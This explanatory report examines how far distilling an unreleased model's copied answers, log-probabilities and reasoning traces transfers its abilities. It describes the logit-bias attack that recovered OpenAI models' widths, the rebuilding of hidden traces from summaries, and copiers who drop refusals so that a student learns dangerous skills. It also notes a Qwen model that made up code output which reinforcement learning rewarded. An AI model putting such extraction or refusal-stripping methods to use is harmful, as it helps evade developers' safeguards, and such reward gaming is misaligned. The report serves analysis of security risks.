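Training on a larger model's transcripts can even make a strong student worse. *SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, which already solved 57.9 percent of SWE-bench Verified, on transcripts that a model three times as large had produced for 5,000 tasks. The student's score fell to 54.8 percent, and it also got worse on two related benchmarks. It improved to between 60.5 and 61.7 percent when the teacher instead scored the tokens of the student's own attempts, which requires log-probabilities. The researchers had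 deliberately left failed transcripts in the training data, and they expect that removing them would recover part of the drop.

That explanation is plausible but uncertain, because Ahmad and colleagues found the opposite. More than half of their transcripts ended without a working fix, and their student model scored 57.1 percent on a multilingual benchmark when trained with these failures and 49.6 percent without them. Dropping the failures also made the dataset much smaller, which may account for some of the difference.

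The coding results suggest that copied transcripts help most when the student model has had little training of the same kind. The buyers best able to use a large dataset of stolen outputs are companies that already have competent coding agents. Their models resemble He's student more than the general Qwen model that gained 34 points, so the stolen outputs would probably help them less.

### Why a thousand examples can be enough

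A thousand traces contain perhaps ten million tokens, compared with trillions in a base model's pretraining data, so they can't supply much knowledge of mathematics. The usual explanation, which *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states directly, is that the reasoning ability was already latent in the base model's weights and the examples brought it out.

The loss helps explain how so little text can do this. A language model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Training raises the score of each token in the teacher's answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the student gave that token. That factor is 0.01 for a token the student gave 99 percent probability and 0.95 for one it gave 5 percent. A strong student would have written most of a trace's tokens anyway, so it learns mainly from the places where it would have done something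 different, such as where the teacher checks a result that the student would have accepted.

However, simply asking the untrained model was not enough to bring out the ability. When Muennighoff and colleagues had it answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, it still did worse than the trained student. Training the much weaker base models of 2023 on far more text did not improve their scores on most benchmarks. Gudibande and colleagues warned that training such a model on answers beyond its knowledge may teach it to guess, since it learns to make confident statements without knowing the facts behind them.

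The number of examples needed to copy an unreleased model's ability depends on how close the student model already is. A company whose own model can almost do a task may need only a few thousand good traces. If only the unreleased model can do the task, the earlier figure of 10,000 traces for a single narrow skill is probably too low.

### Where copying fails

Some student models are too small to learn what they are taught. Gudibande and colleagues improved their students more by using a larger base model than by adding data, and DeepSeek's student still scored nine points below R1 on science questions after training on 800,000 samples. It is hard to tell whether such students lack capacity or training, because better data might still improve them. A buyer whose model has a trillion parameters or more has less reason to worry about capacity than the researchers, most of whose students had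 32 billion or fewer.

The copier also gets only the skills that the prompts call for. Ahmad and colleagues' student model solved 43.1 percent of the multilingual benchmark when trained on Python tasks alone and 57.1 percent when trained on all nine languages. Programming languages are easy to list, but someone copying an unreleased model may not know what it is newly good at, since the developer has published no results. They can't write prompts aimed at a skill they don't know about. An employee who has seen internal evaluations would know more than an intruder.

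On long tasks, unlike single answers, a student's mistakes can compound. During training, the student always continues from the teacher's last step, which is usually sensible. In use, it continues from its own, so one mistake puts it in a situation that is rare in the transcripts, where it is more likely to make another. If a student has a 1 percent chance per step of an error it can't recover from, it gets through 75 steps 47 percent of the time. At 2 percent, this falls to 22 percent. The transcripts Ahmad and colleagues collected averaged between 58 and 131 steps, depending on the teacher and the software around it. In one of the two software frameworks they tested, their student repeated itself until it ran out of turns in 5 to 10 percent of cases. Moving a student to a framework it had not trained in lowered its score by 0.7 to 4.6 points.

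The remedy is to let the student act and have the teacher correct it where it goes wrong. He and colleagues do this with log-probabilities, but text is enough. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) describes a method in which the teacher provides a verified next action for a point the student has reached, and the process repeats as the student improves. The copier therefore needs access to the teacher for longer, because a finished archive of transcripts can't include corrections to mistakes the student hasn't made yet.

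Training on another model's answers can also damage what the student already does well, as it did for Qwen3.5-9B and for the 2023 students that lost factual accuracy. Interconnects reports that researchers have seen many cases of a particular teacher making a student unexpectedly worse. One plausible cause is that the student imitates a style of reasoning it has never practised and uses badly. If so, the damage is shallow, and further training on the student's own earlier answers may undo it. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes a similar method at the company Thinking Machines, which uses a copy of the student from before the fine-tuning as a second teacher to restore the behaviour that the new data erased.

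Raoof and colleagues found that the teacher model with the best benchmark scores did not necessarily produce the best students. natolambert adds that open projects have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model nobody expected. A given student could therefore learn poorly from an unreleased model's transcripts even if that model were the most capable in the world.

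### What the student would gain and lack

A student model trained on an unreleased model's answers would probably pick up that model's way of reasoning and its habits in using tools. The student would improve on tasks like those in the prompts, especially tasks it had done poorly despite having the necessary knowledge. natolambert thinks fine-tuning on a frontier model's answers is most useful when a developer moves into a new field, and gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. The copied answers would give the student a start, but its developer would still have to generate and filter more data and run extensive reinforcement learning before the student could compete with the best open models.

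The student would lack most of the knowledge and skills that the prompts didn't cover, and it would be less reliable than its teacher in long tasks. But a student can surpass its teacher. Interconnects describes a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus inside the company. Anthropic could combine the copied behaviour with everything else it knew about training, whereas a buyer would have only its own methods to add.

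Observers disagree about how much training on a frontier model's answers helps. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls the effect oversold. It accepts that such text is a good way to start a student model off in reasoning, but not that it is the main reason for Chinese developers' progress. The Center for a New American Security argues, in effect, that competitive companies wouldn't go to such trouble for nothing. This is reasonable, but companies do waste money, and the argument doesn't establish how large the gain is. Measuring it would require training the same large model twice, with and without the copied data, which the think tank says would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Until someone does this, the best evidence is the experiments on small student models, which support a useful boost in chosen areas more than a wholesale copy.

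Refusals are the easiest part of the teacher's behaviour to leave out of the student. The student learns to refuse only if the dataset contains refusals, and a copier who filters for useful answers will delete them. If the answers come from an internal variant that refuses less, the dataset may contain few refusals to begin with. Training on the model's answers also would not reproduce the classifiers that screen customers' requests, because those are separate programs.

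Refusals sometimes carry over to the student model. In their 2023 study, Gudibande and colleagues trained student models on ChatGPT conversations, some of which included refusals. The more of these conversations a student trained on, the less toxic its text was. A careless copier might therefore end up with a model that has some of the original's caution, but one who wanted a dangerous skill would select prompts and answers without refusals.

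## What log-probabilities reveal

Someone who copies a model by saving only its text gets one token per step, although the model computed a probability for every token it could have written there. Those probabilities are better training material than the text alone, and they also reveal a few facts about the model itself.

### From hidden vector to probabilities

At each step, most of the network's work goes into producing a list of numbers that represents the text so far, the hidden vector h. The length of this list is the model's width, usually several thousand. The last layer is a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a token's row by h gives that token's score, also known as its logit, so the full list of scores is z = Wh. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities:

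pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Taking logarithms gives log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), so a log-probability is the token's score minus a normalising constant that is the same for every token at that step.

Suppose a model of width two has to continue "She poured the tea into a" with one of only three possible tokens, and h is (2, 1).

| Token | Row of W | Score | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
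| cup | (1, 1) | 3.0 | 0.59 | −0.52 |
| mug | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.36 | −1.02 |
| bowl | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.05 | −3.02 |

If the software picks "cup", the saved text doesn't show that "mug" was almost as likely. The copier could ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers, but estimating the 5 percent for "bowl" with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 470 answers. Counting also works only near the start of an answer, because long answers soon diverge and the same text rarely recurs.

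Suppose the student assigns probabilities of 0.40 to "cup", 0.20 to "mug" and 0.40 to "bowl". Training changes each token's score in proportion to its target probability minus the student's probability. When the target is the single token "cup", the target probability is 1 for "cup" and 0 for the other two.

| | cup | mug | bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change when training on the token "cup" | +0.60 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
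| Change when training on the distribution | +0.19 | +0.16 | −0.35 |

Training on the single token lowers the student's probability for "mug", even though the teacher's is nearly twice as high. Over many samples these errors cancel, and the average change matches the second row. A copier who collects enough text can therefore learn the same thing, but the distribution gives the average immediately, without the noise.

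### The loss and its obstacles

To train on distributions, the copier minimises the soft-label loss:

L = Σₜ KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student)

The sum runs over the positions in the text, and both models' probabilities are those for the next token given everything before it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

Here *a* runs over the whole vocabulary. In the tea example, the divergence is 0.34, and it falls to zero only when the student matches all three of the teacher's probabilities.

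Computing the loss requires the teacher's probability for every token, but commercial interfaces return at most 20. A copier can rescale the visible probabilities to add up to one, or assign the remaining probability to a single "other" category. Rescaling is simple but distorts the target. If only "cup" and "mug" were visible, their probabilities would become 0.62 and 0.38, and the student would be trained to give "bowl" a probability of zero. The distortion is small when the top few tokens hold nearly all the probability, as they often do.

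A mismatch between vocabularies is harder to handle. If the teacher has one token for "teacup" and the student splits the word into "tea" and "cup", the teacher's list contains an entry that the student's lacks, and their positions no longer line up after that word. The copier can compare the two models only where their tokens coincide, or try to convert one set of probabilities into the other, which is difficult with just 20 values. Copied text doesn't have this problem, because the student's software splits it into its own tokens. More access wouldn't help an insider with this, since the rival's student would still have its own vocabulary.

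The method that improved He and colleagues' coding student requires the teacher's log-probabilities for text the teacher did not write. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recount in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that OpenAI once offered log-probabilities for text in the prompt but removed the option. An internal tool that scores any text would therefore be more useful to someone copying the model than one that shows a few alternatives beside each answer.

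### When a teacher's distributions help

Developers use their own models' distributions to train new models from scratch, a form of distillation. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) list Google's Gemma and Gemini and Apple's AFM among the model families that benefited, but they also cite a study in which distillation produced worse models than ordinary training. To work out when it helps, they trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teachers' distributions over existing text. They then measured each student's loss, its average −log p on text it had not trained on.

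They found that a formula of this form predicts the student's loss to within about 1 percent:

L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the student's parameter count, and D is the number of tokens the student trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the experiments. The factor g grows as the teacher improves and depends on how well the student would have done without a teacher. With a larger student and more tokens, the expression in brackets shrinks and the student's loss approaches the teacher's.

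With a modest number of tokens, students trained on distributions did better than students of the same size trained on the text alone. Given enough tokens or computing power, ordinary training caught up with distillation and often overtook it, though larger students needed more of either to reach that point. Ordinary training is limited only by the student's size and data, while distillation is also limited by the teacher.

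A developer who wants only one student and has no teacher should put all the computing power into training the student directly, since training a teacher first always gave a worse result for the same total. Distillation can be worthwhile if the teacher already exists or has other uses. Busbridge and colleagues found that it works best when the developer spends no computing power on training or running the teacher, which is roughly an insider's position.

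Busbridge and colleagues also found that as the teacher improved, the student improved at first and then got worse, an effect known as the capacity gap. In the formula, a better teacher lowers L_T but raises g, and eventually the rise in g is larger than the drop in L_T. The divergence between the two models grew with the teacher's ability in every case, so the teacher became harder for the student to match.

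*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the student's size determines the best size for its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time can be as unsuitable as a large one. A rival with a small student might therefore learn more from an older or weaker internal model than from the best one. The choice of teacher should matter less to a rival whose own model is nearly as capable as the best internal model. However, the experiments stopped at 12.6 billion parameters, and unreleased models are probably far larger.

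These experiments also concern training from scratch, which requires far more text than one account can collect. By the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, the 8 billion tokens in the nine-day collection would suit a model with 400 million parameters. An internal scoring tool could cover much more text in the same time, because a model can process an existing passage's tokens in parallel but generates new ones one at a time. Without such a tool, the realistic use of a teacher's distributions is to fine-tune a large student that already exists. Busbridge and colleagues did not test that, so their results give only a rough idea of how much log-probabilities would add to copied answers.

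### How outputs reveal a model's width

A model's vocabulary may contain 200,000 tokens, but their scores cannot vary independently because they are all computed from the same few thousand numbers in h. If someone collects the full list of scores for many prompts, eventually every new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of lists needed to reach that point is the model's width.

A toy model with five tokens and width two shows how this works. The rows of W for tokens A to E are (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2) and (0, 2). Three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1). An observer sees only the log-probabilities on the left of the table.

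| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 1, minus A | Prompt 2, minus A | Prompt 3, minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.05 | −2.32 | −3.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1.05 | −2.32 | −1.45 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −2.05 | −1.32 | −2.45 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | −1.05 | −1.32 | −0.45 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| E | −3.05 | −1.32 | −4.45 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Each prompt's own normalising constant hides the pattern, but the constant is the same for all five tokens, so subtracting the value for a reference token, here A, removes it. The last column is then exactly twice the prompt 1 column plus the prompt 2 column. Any fourth prompt would also give a combination of those two, so the observer can conclude that the width is two. The number of independent columns is called the rank of the table, and it can't exceed the width.

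The same columns also contain the differences between the rows of W, except that an unknown two-by-two matrix mixes the two dimensions. More queries cannot identify that matrix, because the outputs would be identical if the rest of the network produced hidden vectors with the dimensions mixed and W undid the mixing.

Real outputs contain rounding errors, so redundant columns don't cancel perfectly. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for a sharp drop in the table's singular values, which measure how much each additional dimension contributes. They tested this on six open models of known width and came within one of the true value for five. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model barely used the remaining dimensions.

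### The 2024 studies

In 2023, customers of OpenAI and Google could not see the scores a model gave to every possible next token. OpenAI's interface showed log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a setting called logit bias. Carlini and colleagues showed that customers could combine these two features to reconstruct the hidden scores over many requests. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models.

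| OpenAI model | Width found | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths. The researchers extracted the last layer only from ada and babbage, up to the unavoidable mixing, and deleted the data afterwards.

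The researchers' blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), describes how the affected companies responded. The group thought of the method in 2020 but only realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial interfaces. They notified the companies in December. Google changed its interface after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited requests that combined logit bias with log-probabilities. The method was still possible, but the paper reports that it is about ten times cheaper when customers can use both. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

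Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness, which they reported in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 complete distributions from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, for what they estimated was under $1,000. The singular values dropped between index 4,600 and 4,650. Because developers usually choose powers of two, and faulty outputs can only make the width look larger, they guessed that the true width was 4,096. Open models of that width typically have about 7 billion parameters, but they warned that gpt-3.5-turbo could have many more if it used only some of its weights for each token.

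They also showed that a model's set of possible outputs works as a signature. A complete distribution from one checkpoint of Pythia-70m, a small open model, was consistent with that checkpoint but not with the ones saved just before and after it. A customer could use this signature to detect an unannounced change to a provider's model. In principle, a developer that found stolen distributions could also use it to identify the checkpoint they came from, if the distributions were complete enough.

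Neither study recovered a complete model. Meta's LLaMA 65B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 8,192, so its last layer has about 262 million parameters, or 0.4 percent of the total. Someone with only that layer could not run LLaMA or use the layer to train a better student model. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to recover the preceding layer, because the network applies nonlinear functions there and the linear algebra no longer works. Finlayson and colleagues say that learning the width does not help a competitor improve its own model.

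This leak is worth even less to an insider. Someone with access to complete distributions can find the model's width by collecting slightly more distributions than that width, so they need a few thousand instead of the millions of requests customers had to make. But people with that kind of access probably know the width already or can look it up in a configuration file. An intruder who doesn't know the architecture might gain more, though still little compared with what they could gain by copying the model's answers.

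Log-probabilities continued to reveal technical details after 2024. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used log-probabilities from a single response to identify the number format in which a model stores its scores. They found that OpenAI had used 32-bit numbers for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and a 16-bit format for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. This detail might be of minor interest to a competitor.

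### What interfaces return in late 2026

Customers of the leading developers get fewer log-probabilities from new models than from older ones. According to an October 2026 version of OpenAI's API reference *Create chat completion*, customers can request log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. The reference still lists logit bias, but it says that support for such settings differs between models, especially newer reasoning models, and refers readers to a separate guide.

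Support for log-probabilities has been patchy in practice. Developers in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, tried models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and every model returned the log-probability of its chosen token. Requests for two or more alternatives worked on GPT-5.1 but caused server errors on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 later returned all 20 alternatives, but the smaller GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The requests they posted had reasoning switched off, and an error message quoted in the thread reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". It is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra and its successors return any log-probabilities.

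The restriction on reasoning matters more than the limit of 20 to someone copying the model. Customers get log-probabilities only for answers the model gave without reasoning first, which are likely to be its weakest on hard problems. They get none for the reasoning, from which a student model has the most to learn.

Google has reversed its policy on log-probabilities. At the time of Gemini 1.5, one developer reported in *Get logprobs at output token level* that he hit a daily cap after three requests with log-probabilities. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) officially announced the feature for Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, as a way for developers to see why Gemini chose one word over another. Developers can request between one and 20 candidate tokens per step, according to documentation from the software company LangChain.

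About a year later, the user J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why newer Gemini models had stopped returning log-probabilities (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). A reply, apparently from Google staff, confirmed that the change was intentional and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". The older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. The reply gave no reason for the change. Google may have feared distillation, but it may also have wanted to avoid the cost of supporting a feature that few customers used.

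Anthropic's interface has traditionally returned only text. Customers will therefore struggle to get log-probabilities from a leading developer's newest reasoning model, which makes internal access more valuable.

Little is publicly known about insiders' access to log-probabilities, but common reinforcement learning methods use the log-probabilities of the tokens a model wrote, so training systems have to record or recompute them. OpenAI also published a recent model's log perplexity on the company's own code, which it could calculate only by having the model score existing text. At least one company therefore has, internally, the kind of scoring tool most useful to someone copying a model.

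No developer has published how many employees can use such a tool, whether it works on every unreleased model, or whether it logs each request. An intruder using an ordinary programmer's account might get only text, without log-probabilities. Taking log-probabilities in bulk would also be easier to notice, since even the top 20 for every token in the nine-day collection would take up about 30 times as much storage as the text.

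## What reasoning traces add to a copied dataset

On a hard problem, a reasoning model may write a trace of thousands of tokens before its answer. Customers usually get a summary of this trace, while some insiders can read all of it. If the full trace were much better training material than the summary, those insiders could take something that no customer can buy. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that the full trace is clearly better for a copier who stops after fine-tuning, but the advantage is much less certain for one who continues with reinforcement learning.

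### What a trace contains

Take the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. Depending on their access, a copier could save any of these texts:

| Saved text | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 40 |
| Summary and answer | Counted the multiples of 2 and of 5, corrected for numbers counted twice, and subtracted from 100. The answer is 40. |
| Full trace and answer | There are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, so 100 − 50 − 20 = 30. Check this on 1 to 10: only 1, 3, 7 and 9 remain. That is 4 in 10, so it should be 40 in 100. The multiples of 10 came off twice. There are 10 of them, and 30 + 10 = 40. |

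Fine-tuning on the bare answer makes the student more likely to write "40" after this question, which helps little if the next question asks about 3 and 7, where the answer is 57. Fine-tuning on the full trace makes each line of the working more likely, and the same lines with different numbers solve the new question.

Written steps also make the problem easier. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so a student that must answer immediately can do little computation first. Suppose it answers correctly 5 percent of the time without written steps, but gets each of five written steps right 95 percent of the time. Writing the steps raises its chance of a correct answer to 77 percent.

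Many models show some working in their visible answers, but usually only the steps that succeeded. The trace above also contains a mistake, the check that exposed it, and the correction. A student model trained on it learns to test a result on a small case before relying on it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, says traces are so valuable for training because they can contain information that the final answer leaves out.

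The summary is somewhere in between. It includes the correction for double counting, so a reader who knows some arithmetic could reconstruct the calculation, but it omits the wrong total of 30 and how the model detected the error.

A model can also learn bad reasoning from traces. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* describes a 2026 contest in which more than 5,000 people tried to improve the same open model's performance on puzzles with hidden rules. The strongest entrants trained on traces rather than bare answers, but they checked the traces first, because a model can learn the wrong shortcut even from a convincing trace. Muennighoff and colleagues had done well with a dataset in which nearly half the answers were wrong. Their student model may have needed mainly to learn to reason at length, whereas a model can learn little from a puzzle trace besides the rule it reaches, even when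 that rule is wrong.

Reasoning traces can be much shorter and still retain most of their training value. For *Compress-Distill* (2026), researchers collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two large open models and had other models shorten them to between 9 and 21 percent of their original length. Students trained on the short versions kept up to 96 percent of the accuracy of students trained on the originals, and their answers were 3 to 19 times shorter. The original traces still gave the best accuracy for both teachers and at every student size. Truncating the traces to the same length usually did no better than having models shorten them, and often did worse, so which content is kept matters as well as how much.

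### Traces rebuilt from visible outputs

If a short version of a reasoning trace preserves most of its value, a copier might be able to reconstruct a useful trace from it. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested a method called Trace Inversion. A separate model, trained on openly available reasoning, receives a question with the visible summary and answer, and writes a plausible trace that connects them. A student model must be able to learn from this trace, but it doesn't have to match the hidden one.

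They applied this to GPT-5 mini, a commercial OpenAI model that hides its traces, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the resulting synthetic traces. They trained a second copy of Qwen on GPT-5 mini's unmodified answers and summaries. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the first copy scored 77.6 percent and the second scored 56.8 percent. The difference was larger on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from India's engineering entrance exam, where they scored 42.3 and 11.7 percent.

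The gains were smaller when Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek's R1 as the teacher and pretended that its public traces were hidden.

| Student | Test | Answers and summaries | Synthetic traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 63.0 | 71.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 | 45.8 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | JEEBench | 24.0 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | JEEBench | 18.2 | 24.2 |

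R1's real traces averaged about 6,100 tokens and the summaries about 430, so the second model had to supply more than nine tenths of the text. The traces it wrote were nearly as long as the real ones and shared about half their words. All the results improved except Llama's on a programming test.

The gap of almost 21 points for GPT-5 mini probably overstates the value of traces, because training on answers and summaries may have made the student worse. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that the base version of the same Qwen model scored 64.2 percent on MATH500 with no further training. A version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics questions, without copying from a stronger model, scored 78.8 percent. Zhang's and Javaheri's groups tested different versions of the model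 under different conditions, so a difference of a point or two is not meaningful. But a copier with a decent set of questions and enough computing power for reinforcement learning might have reached about the same score without GPT-5 mini.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Zhang and colleagues measured their students straight after fine-tuning. Javaheri and colleagues argue that this is too early, because a rival company that had copied a model would surely continue with reinforcement learning. They compared the possible training routes on base models from three families, using the same mathematics questions for each route. The teacher was usually a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been through reinforcement learning. The table gives the average percentage over three tests: MATH500, the similar Minerva Math, and GSM8K, an easier set of school word problems.

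| Student | Untrained | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |

Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in every row of the table. It also did better on two of three larger models, on which the researchers lacked the resources to test the two methods combined. The exception was a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, which often wrote Python code and made up the code's output. Reinforcement learning made it do this more because the made-up output was often right, while distillation stopped it because the teacher's solutions contained no code.

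Doing both was best for every student that went through it, but copying added 6 or 7 points for Llama and Gemma and only 0.5 to 1.3 for the Qwen models. Javaheri and colleagues warn that Qwen models can improve under reinforcement learning even when the rewards are meaningless, which makes it hard to draw conclusions from them. It may also simply be that the teacher had little to add, because Qwen's developer had probably already trained these models on plenty of mathematical reasoning.

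Combining distillation with reinforcement learning works because the latter can only strengthen what the student already does some of the time. If the student solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts, eight attempts have an 8 percent chance of producing at least one success to learn from. At 10 percent per attempt, that chance is 57 percent. Distillation therefore only needs to make correct solutions common enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen them, even if the student is still unreliable.

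Javaheri and colleagues drew 256 answers to each question from every model. Reinforcement learning gave better accuracy on a single attempt, but distillation made the student more likely to be right at least once in many attempts.

They trace the difference to the two kinds of training. Fine-tuning penalises the student heavily for giving a very low probability to anything the teacher wrote, so the student spreads its probability over many approaches, including some it will carry out badly. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward has no such penalty. It concentrates the student's probability on approaches that already work and may abandon the rest.

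### Full traces against rebuilt ones

This division of labour suggests that the copied traces can be fairly crude. Javaheri and colleagues tested this with a teacher model whose full traces they had. They trained one copy of Llama-3.2-3B on those traces and another on traces that a small, weak model had rebuilt from summaries, then put both through the same reinforcement learning.

| Material copied first | Average before reinforcement learning | GSM8K after | Minerva Math after | MATH500 after |
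|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| Full traces | 19.8 | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 |
| Traces rebuilt from summaries | 14.9 | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 |

Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on full traces was ahead by 5 points. Afterwards, the two scored about the same on the harder tests, averaging 21.5 and 21.8 percent. A student that had copied nothing averaged 16.1 percent.

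The researchers emphasise the harder tests, because copiers want help with problems their own models can't solve. But on GSM8K, the student with rebuilt traces was 12 points behind and did worse than the one that had copied nothing. Another round of both kinds of training, on harder questions, removed that deficit but put the full-trace student ahead by 2.6 points on Minerva Math and 1.8 on MATH500. The MATH500 difference could easily be chance, since a score near 20 percent on 500 problems has a standard error of 1.8 points. Together, the two differences are weak evidence that full traces regain their advantage as the student improves.

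Javaheri and colleagues found that, in their setting, the benefit of rebuilt traces didn't come from the small model that wrote them. They tested this because such traces contain some of the writing model's own reasoning. After reinforcement learning, students trained on solutions the small model wrote without seeing the summaries did no better than students that had copied nothing. Training directly on the summaries didn't help either. The useful information came from the summaries, but the student could use it only when it was written out as step-by-step reasoning.

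They then repeated the experiment with three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For the first two, they also had the full traces, obtained through a flaw that they reported to the companies. Student models trained on rebuilt traces again performed about as well as those trained on the real ones.

However, this test was poorly suited to finding a difference. After reinforcement learning, the students trained on full traces averaged 29.1 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the teacher and 28.8 percent with GPT-5 mini. The same student had reached 30.5 percent with the far weaker 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The student was too small to benefit from a much better teacher, so it was unlikely to benefit from a more complete record of that teacher's reasoning. The questions were also easy for the commercial models. Half of Claude's traces were no longer than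 175 tokens, about the length of a paragraph, so there was very little for the summaries to leave out.

### OpenAI's study of cyber skills

OpenAI tested how much hacking ability a student could pick up from a teacher's legitimate work on harder tasks, which require many steps with software tools. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the teacher's tasks were in programming and defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI fine-tuned separate copies of a single pretrained student on two kinds of dataset. One contained the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that a user of the teacher normally sees. The other contained the teacher's exact reasoning traces.

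After fine-tuning, the students with exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI then trained the students further with reinforcement learning and tested them at several inference budgets, which limit how much computing a model may use on a task. OKDIARIO reports that the exact-trace student was then ahead only at the largest budget tested, and that the other student did better at smaller ones. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets". OKDIARIO's account is more specific and less favourable to full traces.

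Neither article gives scores, so the lead at the top budget could be large or trivial. OpenAI concluded that protecting the exact reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the results it reported are mixed enough that they don't look chosen for publicity. The largest budget may also matter most for security, because someone trying to break into a valuable system would presumably let the model run for as long as it was useful.

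### Whether the studies conflict

Results measured immediately after fine-tuning are consistent across the studies. Full traces worked better than compressed traces in *Compress-Distill*, rebuilt traces in the work of Javaheri and colleagues, and summaries in OpenAI's study. Zhang and colleagues' finding that synthetic traces worked better than summaries fits this pattern.

Javaheri and colleagues found that almost no advantage on hard mathematics remained after reinforcement learning, while OpenAI found that some remained at its largest budget. These results seem to conflict, but the two groups tested very different things.

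| | Javaheri and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Short mathematics problems | Cybersecurity benchmarks |
| Alternative to full traces | Traces rebuilt from summaries | Summaries, answers and tool interactions as users see them |
| Student | 3 billion parameters | One pretrained model, size not given in the press accounts |
| Limit on the student's answer | 2,048 tokens | Several budgets |
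| Advantage of full traces after reinforcement learning | Almost none on hard problems after one round, small after two | Only at the largest budget |

A student trained on full traces learns to reason at length, with checks and false starts. With a small budget, it may use up the budget before it finishes. NVIDIA saw this happen in its contest, where long traces could contain the right logic and still fail. With a large budget, reasoning this way gives the student more chances to notice and fix its mistakes. That would explain why OpenAI's ranking of the two students changed with the budget, although nobody has tested this explanation directly.

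It would also explain why the mathematics experiments found so little. Javaheri and colleagues report that their students' answers fit within the 2,048-token limit during reinforcement learning, and that raising the limit to 8,192 made no difference. None of the problems rewarded very long reasoning, so the experiments include nothing comparable to OpenAI's largest budget.

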